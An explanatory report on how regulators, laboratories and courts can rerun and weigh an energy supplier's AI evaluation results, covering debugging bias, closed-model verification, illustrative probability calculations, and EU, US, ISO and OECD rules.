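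For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The organisations may have chosen different prompts, as the three institutes did on SQuAD2.0, so this figure isn't the failure rate for reruns. So few settings are recorded that a reader usually can't tell whether a difference comes from a deliberate choice, a mistake or chance.

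### Rerunning the supplier's suite

Suppose the laboratory has the full package and the regulator has fixed a margin of one percentage point. The laboratory should first rescore the supplier's old answers with its own parser and grader. This is the easiest check because it needs no new answers from the model. If the supplier's 481 passes become 470, the two graders scored at least 11 answers differently, and someone can read them.

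Rescoring would have exposed the parsing difference in the 2024 pilot within minutes. It couldn't have corrected for the token limit, because the log doesn't contain text the model never generated. Someone reading the log could still have suspected the limit, since many answers would have stopped mid-sentence at about the same length.

The people who rescore the old answers shouldn't also run the new test. If the engineers running it know which 19 prompts the supplier's model failed, they will look harder for faults in their own setup when the model fails one of the other 481.

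The next step is a small run of perhaps 20 prompts to check that the setup works. The Network's guide recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger ones until the evaluators are confident. Each of the 20 prompts is worth five points, so the run gives almost no information about the score. The laboratory should judge the run by whether every answer is complete, every tool responds and a scripted correct refund passes. It should not keep adjusting the setup until the score is close to 96%.

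The laboratory then freezes its settings and runs the full suite as many times as it said it would. It sends the result to the regulator before discussing it with the supplier. Suppose it gets 462 passes (92.4%). The gap is 3.8 points, well outside the margin, so the laboratory has to find out why.

Error messages and transcripts often show why the second laboratory's score differs from the supplier's. If they don't, the laboratory can switch one component at a time, such as the container, the model provider or the simulated customer, to the supplier's version and check whether the score changes. With five components, this takes five extra runs, whereas trying every combination takes 32 in total.

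Swapping one component at a time can miss a fault that has two causes. Suppose the package left out the resource limits, and 19 long conversations need both more memory and more time than the laboratory allowed. Adopting only one of the supplier's limits doesn't raise the score, because the conversations still run out of the other resource, so an engineer might rule out both limits as causes. The laboratory can avoid this by also starting from the supplier's complete setup and substituting its own components one at a time. Either of the laboratory's limits alone will then make the 19 conversations fail.

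Rerunning only the prompts whose results changed saves money, but it can produce a false explanation. Suppose the model passes some of those prompts half the time. They were selected because they happened to fail in the laboratory, so about half of them will pass on the next attempt even if nobody changes anything. An engineer who had just swapped the container would probably attribute those passes to the swap. The laboratory should therefore rerun the same prompts equally often with the old container and compare the results.

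Once the laboratory has found the cause of a discrepancy, it should report the original score, the corrected score and what it changed. Singapore's institute did this in the pilot, printing "96.2 (updated from 89.9)". Without the original score, readers would have seen three similar scores and missed the most useful finding of the exercise.

### Why shared debugging weakens the evidence

The three institutes were right to fix their code together, because their aim was to learn how to test. For a regulator checking whether a supplier's score is correct, however, agreement after joint debugging is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt.

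The main difficulty is that people stop looking for mistakes once their results match. If all three institutes had used the faulty parser, they might all have reported about 90% and seen no reason to check. A supplier and a laboratory that debug together will find mistakes only one of them made, but can easily miss the ones they share.

Suppose two teams each write their own parser, and each has a 20% chance of making a particular mistake. If they work separately, there is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that both make the mistake and agree on a wrong score, and a 32% chance that only one does, which shows up as a difference between their scores. If the laboratory instead installs the supplier's parser, the chance that both have the mistake rises to 20%, and comparing scores will never reveal it. Working separately helps less than this in practice, because engineers tend to make similar mistakes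 and often build on the same open-source software. The pilot reduced the risk of shared mistakes by using two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

But separate code also creates differences unrelated to the model, as Singapore and Korea found. A laboratory can get most of the benefit of both approaches by running the supplier's package as delivered and writing only its own parser and grader. These take relatively little work to build, and the laboratory can test them on the stored answers.

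The Network's guide suggests using a few trial questions to check that results are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores, and investigating any large discrepancy. This is sensible for an evaluator worried about receiving a degraded version of the model. But it introduces bias when a laboratory's job is to check the developer's score, because an incorrect result close to that score gets less scrutiny than a correct one far from it. The laboratory should apply the same checks however close its score is to the developer's.

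The guide's advice on adjusting prompts to get the best out of a model would also remedy much of this problem. It recommends that evaluators adjust prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, keeping back roughly 20% to 30% of the questions for the final result. A supplier and a laboratory could divide the suite in the same way, debugging together on 375 prompts before the laboratory runs the other 125 without further changes.

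The two laboratories' scores should also agree on the 125 prompts if they have fixed a real fault, but probably won't if they have only adjusted the setup until the totals matched. With 125 prompts, the standard error is nearly two percentage points for a model that passes 95% of them, so this check will catch large problems but not small ones. For an important decision, the regulator could ask a third laboratory that took no part in the debugging to run the corrected suite.

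### Closed models

Rerunning the suite is easiest when the laboratory has the model's weights. Energy suppliers usually rent their models, so they may not have the weights, and the company that does may refuse to share them. Without the weights, the laboratory has four ways to test the model.

| Access | What it shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| API | How the service answered on the day | Which weights and software produced the answers |
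| Supervised run at the developer's site | How the model that the developer presented performed in front of witnesses | Whether the developer's machine identified the model truthfully |
| Hardware-attested run | That the agreed software and weights ran on a genuine chip | Whether someone tampered with the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | That a fixed set of weights produced each answer | What happened outside the model, such as in the billing database |

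API access lets the laboratory test the service that customers use, which is an advantage. But if its score differs from the supplier's, the laboratory may be unable to rule out a change by the provider as the cause. Baek and colleagues reached all three of their agents through APIs, so such a change is another possible cause of the gap for agent B.

In a supervised run, laboratory staff visit the developer, watch an engineer load the weights, and run the suite there. They can record a hash of the weights and compare it with one the developer lodged with the regulator earlier. But the developer's computer calculates the hash, so a dishonest developer could make it display any value. Staff can make this harder by bringing their own software on a machine they control. The developer may also see the prompts, so the laboratory should assume it can't reuse them as a secret test.

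Hardware attestation uses a chip instead of a witness. The chip calculates a digest of the software as it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The software, which both sides have agreed on, then calculates a digest of the weights and adds it to the signed record. The laboratory checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares both digests with the expected values. A secure enclave like the one in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot can provide such a record while hiding the prompts from the developer.

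The laboratory has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also has to consider who holds the machine, because someone with physical access may be able to extract the signing key. This is a particular concern when the developer runs the test in its own data centre. Attestation also doesn't prevent selective reporting, so the laboratory should still supply the random seeds after the developer has committed to a model.

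A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then produces a mathematical proof that those weights generate that answer from the prompt. The laboratory can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so a developer with a large model might prove only a sample of its answers. The laboratory should choose that sample after it has received all the answers. Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while models use rounded decimals, so the developer may have to convert the model first. Because rounding can change an answer, the converted model may sometimes give different text from the one customers use.

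Even a perfect proof covers only the model's text, so the laboratory still has to check the test database for any refund the model promised.

All these methods except the API test a copy of the model that the developer has set aside, which may differ from what customers get. The laboratory can check this by sending a few hundred ordinary prompts to both the copy and the live service. Statistical tests for a substituted model need a trusted copy, and an attested copy could serve as one. The laboratory could run the full suite once on the attested copy, then repeat the smaller comparison with the live service every week.

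## How much weight a reproduced result deserves with regulators and courts

If an independent laboratory also passes the energy supplier's model, the regulator should be more confident that the model is safe. The size of that increase depends on which mistakes the two runs could share. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 models, half of them safe and half unsafe. Safe models always pass the suite, but 20% of unsafe models also pass. Five percent of unsafe models pass in every laboratory because of a fault in the suite itself, such as a grader that overlooks leaked account numbers. Another 15% pass because of local errors, such as a broken database connection that leaves the model with no account numbers to leak.

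All 500 safe models and 100 unsafe ones pass the supplier's run. A model that has passed once therefore has a 500/600, or 83%, chance of being safe.

An independent laboratory then tests the same models. The 25 unsafe models that passed because of the suite's fault pass again. In the first test, local errors let through 75 of the other 475 unsafe models, or 15.8%. The laboratory makes its own errors at the same rate, so about 12 of those 75 pass a second time. Only 37 unsafe models pass both tests, along with the 500 safe ones, so a model that passes twice has a 93% chance of being safe (500/537).

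| Passes in independent laboratories | Unsafe models that passed every time | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 37 | 93.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 94.9% |
| Any number | At least 25 | At most 95.2% |

After n passes, the chance is:

1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ)

Each rerun shrinks the last term, but the 0.05 stays, so no number of reruns can raise the chance above about 95%. A regulator that overlooked the suite's fault would multiply 20% by 20% and conclude that the chance was 96% after two passes and 99% after three.

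The chance that a model is safe after passing also depends on how common safe models are. If only one model in five were safe, one pass would raise that chance from 20% to 56% and a second would raise it to 77%, but further passes could never raise it above 83%.

### Laboratories that share a cloud or a harness

Now suppose the laboratory rents servers from the supplier's cloud provider and installs the supplier's harness, and this shared setup causes two-thirds of the local errors. Those errors occur in both runs, so 75 unsafe models pass every time instead of 25, and the second pass raises the chance that a model is safe only from 83% to 87%. If the two runs shared every source of error, the second pass would not raise that chance at all.

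Adding more laboratories on the same cloud hardly helps, because the limit is now 87%. The regulator would learn more by moving one rerun to a different provider and harness. It should therefore ask each laboratory to list the components it shares with the supplier, because the number of laboratories is by itself a poor measure of how independent their results are.

Reading the suite can also add more than another rerun. Suppose two independent laboratories have passed the model, and a reviewer who would notice the suite's fault half the time finds nothing wrong. If the fault is equally common in suites for safe and unsafe models, the review raises the chance that the model is safe from 93.1% to 95.2%, slightly more than a pass from a third laboratory would. It also raises the limit that further passes can approach from 95.2% to 97.5%. If the reviewer does find the fault, the chance falls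 back to 50% however many laboratories have passed the model, because safe and unsafe models pass a faulty suite equally often.

Nobody knows the real percentages for a customer-service suite. Given how many faults reviewers found in popular coding benchmarks, 5% could easily be too low for a new suite that only its authors have read.

### What the EU accepts as reproducible

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer than any American rule to requiring reproducible results. It covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it might bind the company that made a supplier's model but not the supplier. Signatories agree to carry out evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The code lists these as parts of one standard and doesn't rank them.

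The text accepts four kinds of proof that results are reproducible: an independent reproduction, a secure handover of material to the AI Office, a successful peer review, or the use of publicly available APIs, evaluation standards and tools. Only an independent reproduction requires anyone to run the test again. Public tools make a rerun easier, but using them doesn't reveal whether a database connection broke during the developer's run. The AI Office should give that kind of proof much less weight than a completed reproduction.

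Many automated tests don't have to meet the standard of rigour that applies to full assessments. Signatories promise "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points in a model's life, and the *Code of Practice* gives automated evaluations as an example. The exemption is reasonable if developers use these tests only to decide when to do more thorough ones, but they shouldn't later present the results as evidence that the model is safe.

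Developers must give the AI Office a report by the time they release a model, although the Office can allow a short delay. The report includes all relevant results, an explanation of the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a grader had wrongly passed 25 of 500 answers, five random samples would include at least one of those errors only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any important evaluation.

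Small differences between scores can also determine how much outside scrutiny a model gets. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one if it meets several conditions. One is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. The developer then no longer has to give independent evaluators free access to the model for that risk. Since scores can vary by a few points between identical runs, a developer could qualify by luck. The signatories agree to include a wide safety margin for measurement error, but the text doesn't specify how wide.

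Following the *Code of Practice* is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The European Commission can demand documents under Article 91. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if these documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

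Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk from its model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing the Commission access to the model. The Act scheduled this power to fine to start on 2 August 2026.

The EU has therefore given itself the power to rerun tests but does not require a rerun each time. This can work even if the AI Office seldom reruns tests, as long as developers think it might and must keep enough material for a rerun to succeed.

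### American audit laws and the White House accord

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

The Act's audit provisions don't mention reproducibility. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and met the Act's other duties. A developer could pass this audit even if nobody had rerun any of its safety tests.

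To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may forbid copying or removing them and may require the auditor to read them on site. An auditor under these restrictions could watch the developer run a test but couldn't repeat it on other machines.

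An auditor could still decide that a rerun is necessary. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards. In financial auditing, these standards include "reperformance", in which an auditor independently repeats one of the company's procedures. An auditor could similarly rerun a sample of safety tests. If a developer's own framework promised independent reruns, the auditor would have to check that they took place.

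The state may find it hard to judge the audit for itself, because the report that the developer sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is redacted. DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some.

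California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far third parties were involved, but it doesn't require anyone to reproduce the results. New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law.

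Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, and it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), none of which necessarily involves a second laboratory.

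*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The control standards would be an obvious place to require companies to keep tests that can be rerun. Without a requirement like this, an auditor could confirm that a company tests its models without learning whether the scores are right.

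### Accrediting the laboratory

Regulators of other products often check the laboratory instead of repeating its tests. The main international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body such as UKAS in Britain sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and accredits it for particular types of test.

An accredited laboratory has to be impartial, use suitable methods and evaluate the uncertainty of its results. Its records must contain enough information for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. A regulator can then order a rerun only when it doubts a result.

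The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where possible. They often do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to many laboratories and gives each one a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser treats as correct, and σ is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while a value beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory should look for a fault.

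An organiser could send 12 laboratories the same suite and open-weight model. If X is 96.0% and σ is 1.3 points, a laboratory that scores 94.5% has a z of −1.2 and can carry on. One that scores 92.0% has a z of −3.1 and should investigate before it tests any supplier's product. In 2024, a comparison of this kind led Singapore's AI safety institute to find mistakes that had lowered its score by about six points.

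One round of proficiency testing can support all of a laboratory's tests of the same type for the next year or so, which makes it much cheaper than rerunning each supplier's suite. However, a laboratory may take more care over a proficiency test than over its ordinary work. Organisers also often calculate X from the participants' own results, so a fault in the suite that affects every laboratory becomes part of the "correct" answer. In the illustrative calculation, accreditation and proficiency testing can reduce the 15% of wrong passes that come from local errors, but not the 5% that come from the suite.

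### Chemical studies that regulators don't repeat

Chemical safety provides the strongest counterexample to a strict rerun rule. The OECD has had a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept its data when they assess the chemical. They can't make the company repeat the study just because it took place abroad. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year. It also spares the animals that repeat studies would use.

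Regulators who accept laboratory safety studies have good reason to worry about fraud. In the 1970s, US investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated data in such studies. Regulators responded with rules for how laboratories work, called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Under GLP, a study director approves a written plan before the study starts. Quality-assurance staff who don't work on the study check that the laboratory follows the plan, and the laboratory archives the raw data. Government inspectors visit the laboratory and trace some finished reports back to the original records. Experts from other countries evaluate each government's inspection programme.

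Similar controls would help with the supplier's suite, especially because a written plan would fix the number of runs in advance. In the illustrative calculation, if inspection cut the rate of wrong passes caused by local errors from 15% to 2%, a single pass would raise the probability that the system is safe to 93%, the same as passes from two independent laboratories without inspection.

The comparison has limits, though, because chemical regulators do rely on reproducibility. They mostly establish it for the method rather than for each study. Before the OECD adopts a test guideline, several laboratories normally try the method and compare their results. The supplier wrote its own prompts and grader, and no such trial has shown that another laboratory would get the same score. A model behind an API may also change from one year to the next, unlike a chemical. AI testing has no network of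 government inspectors comparable to the one for chemical testing.

A well-documented test can still be invalid. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues argued in 2009 that regulators had given too much weight to Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In their view, those studies used insensitive methods, and regulators had discounted many academic studies for not following GLP, even though they found harm. A regulator that accepted only inspected AI tests could make the same mistake by dismissing an academic's evidence that a model leaks data. Mutual Acceptance of Data offers some protection, because it requires a country to accept the data but not the company's conclusion that the chemical is safe.

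The OECD's experience shows that a regulator doesn't need to rerun every result indefinitely. An energy regulator could adopt a common suite, have eight laboratories try it on the same model, and then accept suppliers' own runs subject to inspection. If 20 suppliers each update their model four times a year, rerunning every result would take 80 reruns annually. Using the common suite would instead require one trial for each new version of the suite, plus inspections. But until a regulator has held such a trial and hired the inspectors, a rerun may be the only independent check on a supplier's score.

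### What American courts would ask

A customer whose account number leaked might sue the supplier, and the supplier might offer its 96.2% result as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. In a US federal court, the judge would decide whether to admit the evidence, which lets the jury hear it, and the jury would then decide how much weight it deserves.

If an expert presents the score, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The supplier must show that each of the following is more likely than not: the testimony would help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, and the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a 2023 amendment wrote this standard of proof into the rule because many courts had been treating its requirements as questions of weight rather than admissibility.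 A judge therefore shouldn't admit a doubtful test just because the customer's lawyer can criticise it later.

Courts judge a method's reliability using factors that the Supreme Court set out in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has a known error rate, whether standards control its use, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. A successful rerun helps with several of these factors, but courts apply them flexibly and don't require a rerun.

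In a footnote in *Daubert*, the Court wrote that scientists use "reliability" for consistent results and "validity" for whether a principle supports what it is meant to show. It then held that legal reliability depends on scientific validity. If two laboratories agreed because both used an outdated refund period, their results would be consistent but not valid.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a more demanding approach in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It considered a forensic method valid only if studies had shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison met this standard, even though one study indicated that false matches could be as common as one in 18 cases. Firearms analysis fell short in PCAST's view, because researchers had published only one properly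 designed study of its accuracy. Bite-mark analysis did much worse, since examiners couldn't even agree whether an injury was a human bite.

PCAST, like the OECD, wanted the method to be reproducible, as measured across many examiners and samples. It also wanted evidence that the examiner in a given case could apply the method reliably, but it did not ask for a second examiner to repeat every comparison in criminal cases. For the supplier's suite, the equivalent would be a study of how often the suite passes models known to be unsafe. Rerunning the 500 prompts on one model can't measure that error rate.

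The Justice Department rejected PCAST's recommendations on admissibility, and courts have mostly continued to admit firearms evidence, though some limit what the expert may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that an examiner could testify that marks on bullets were consistent with a particular gun, but not that the bullets definitely came from it. When nobody has reproduced a supplier's score, regulators can likewise accept a weaker claim than the supplier would like to make.

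### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it may not apply if a party presents a computer's output without one. For example, a technician who ran a facial-recognition program might know nothing about its reliability. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on "machine-generated" evidence to close this gap. On 7 May 2026, the advisory committee decided not to advance the rule for now.

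Furman reports that the committee also revised the draft. The new version applies Rule 702's requirements to the output of artificial intelligence. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Reproducibility is one consideration among several, not a condition. The accompanying note lists whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, along with matters such as whether independent bodies have evaluated the system and whether the opposing party can get access to it.

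The draft note also points out that a lawyer can cross-examine an expert in front of the jury but can't cross-examine a program, so it suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. Letting the other side run the system with its own inputs would partly substitute for cross-examination, and the court would often learn more from this than from repeating the original inputs.

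Any version of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), and may never do so. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether courts need the rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a letter from the advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. For now, the supplier would probably have an engineer explain the score as an expert under Rule 702. If the supplier offered the score without an expert, Rule 707 might one day apply, because a language model graded some of the answers.

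Regulators are usually freer than courts to consider an unreproduced score. In formal hearings, US agencies can receive almost any documentary evidence that isn't irrelevant or needlessly repetitive, so they can accept the score and give it little weight. A law that barred regulators from considering such scores would turn a question of weight into one of admissibility. Excluding the scores makes sense for courts, which worry that a precise number will impress a jury too much. A regulator with technical staff needs less protection, and an unreproduced score may still help it find something worth testing.

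### What a failed rerun means

The illustrative calculation assumed that safe models always pass, so a single failure would prove a model unsafe. In real tests, safe models can also fail because of crashes and other local problems. Suppose they do so 10% of the time, independently in each laboratory, and the other figures stay the same. Suppose also that the supplier's run passes and the laboratory's run fails.

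| What the laboratory finds | Result that still counts | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No cause yet | Both the pass and the fail | 42% |
| A fault in its own setup caused the fail | The pass | 82% |
| A broken tool in the supplier's setup caused the pass | The fail | 11% |
| The suite's scoring rules are wrong | Neither | 50% |

The scores are the same in all four rows. Knowing only that the results disagree leaves the regulator slightly less confident that the model is safe than it was before any testing, but learning the cause can make the model look either fairly safe or probably unsafe. The regulator should therefore find the cause of a failed rerun before drawing any conclusion about safety.

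Drug manufacturers already work under a rule like this. If a batch fails a quality test, US Food and Drug Administration guidance requires the laboratory to investigate before it discards the result. The laboratory may discard the result if it can show that it made a mistake, such as using the wrong dilution. It can't repeat the test until the batch passes, which a federal court condemned in *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993). If the investigation finds no error, the failing result still counts when the company decides whether to release the batch.

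A later pass shouldn't cancel the laboratory's failing result. The regulator should set a deadline for finding out why the results differ and withhold approval until then, because it is the supplier who claims that the model is safe. If nobody has found the cause by the deadline, both results count and the supplier hasn't shown that the model is safe. The regulator can refuse approval on that basis without declaring the model unsafe.

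A model already in use needs a different default, because switching it off also affects customers. The regulator could let it keep answering questions about tariffs but block its access to account details during the investigation. Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, a developer must update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its risk assessment is materially inaccurate. An unexplained failed rerun of an important test could be such grounds.

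Sometimes the laboratory can't run the suite because files or passwords are missing. The regulator then learns nothing about the model, and the supplier's score still has no independent support. If approval could go ahead while the rerun was postponed, suppliers would have a reason to hand over incomplete packages.

A laboratory may also get a much better score than the supplier did. Nobody has an obvious reason to complain when 96% becomes 99%, but the increase may come from a lenient grader or from crashed prompts that the harness counted as passes. The regulator should ask for the cause here as well.

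A confirmed leak matters even if no rerun repeats it, but the laboratory still needs to find out why it happened. The laboratory may have left out the instruction telling the model to check a caller's identity, in which case the leak came from a setup that customers never use. If the setup was correct, the leak reveals a real fault in the product.
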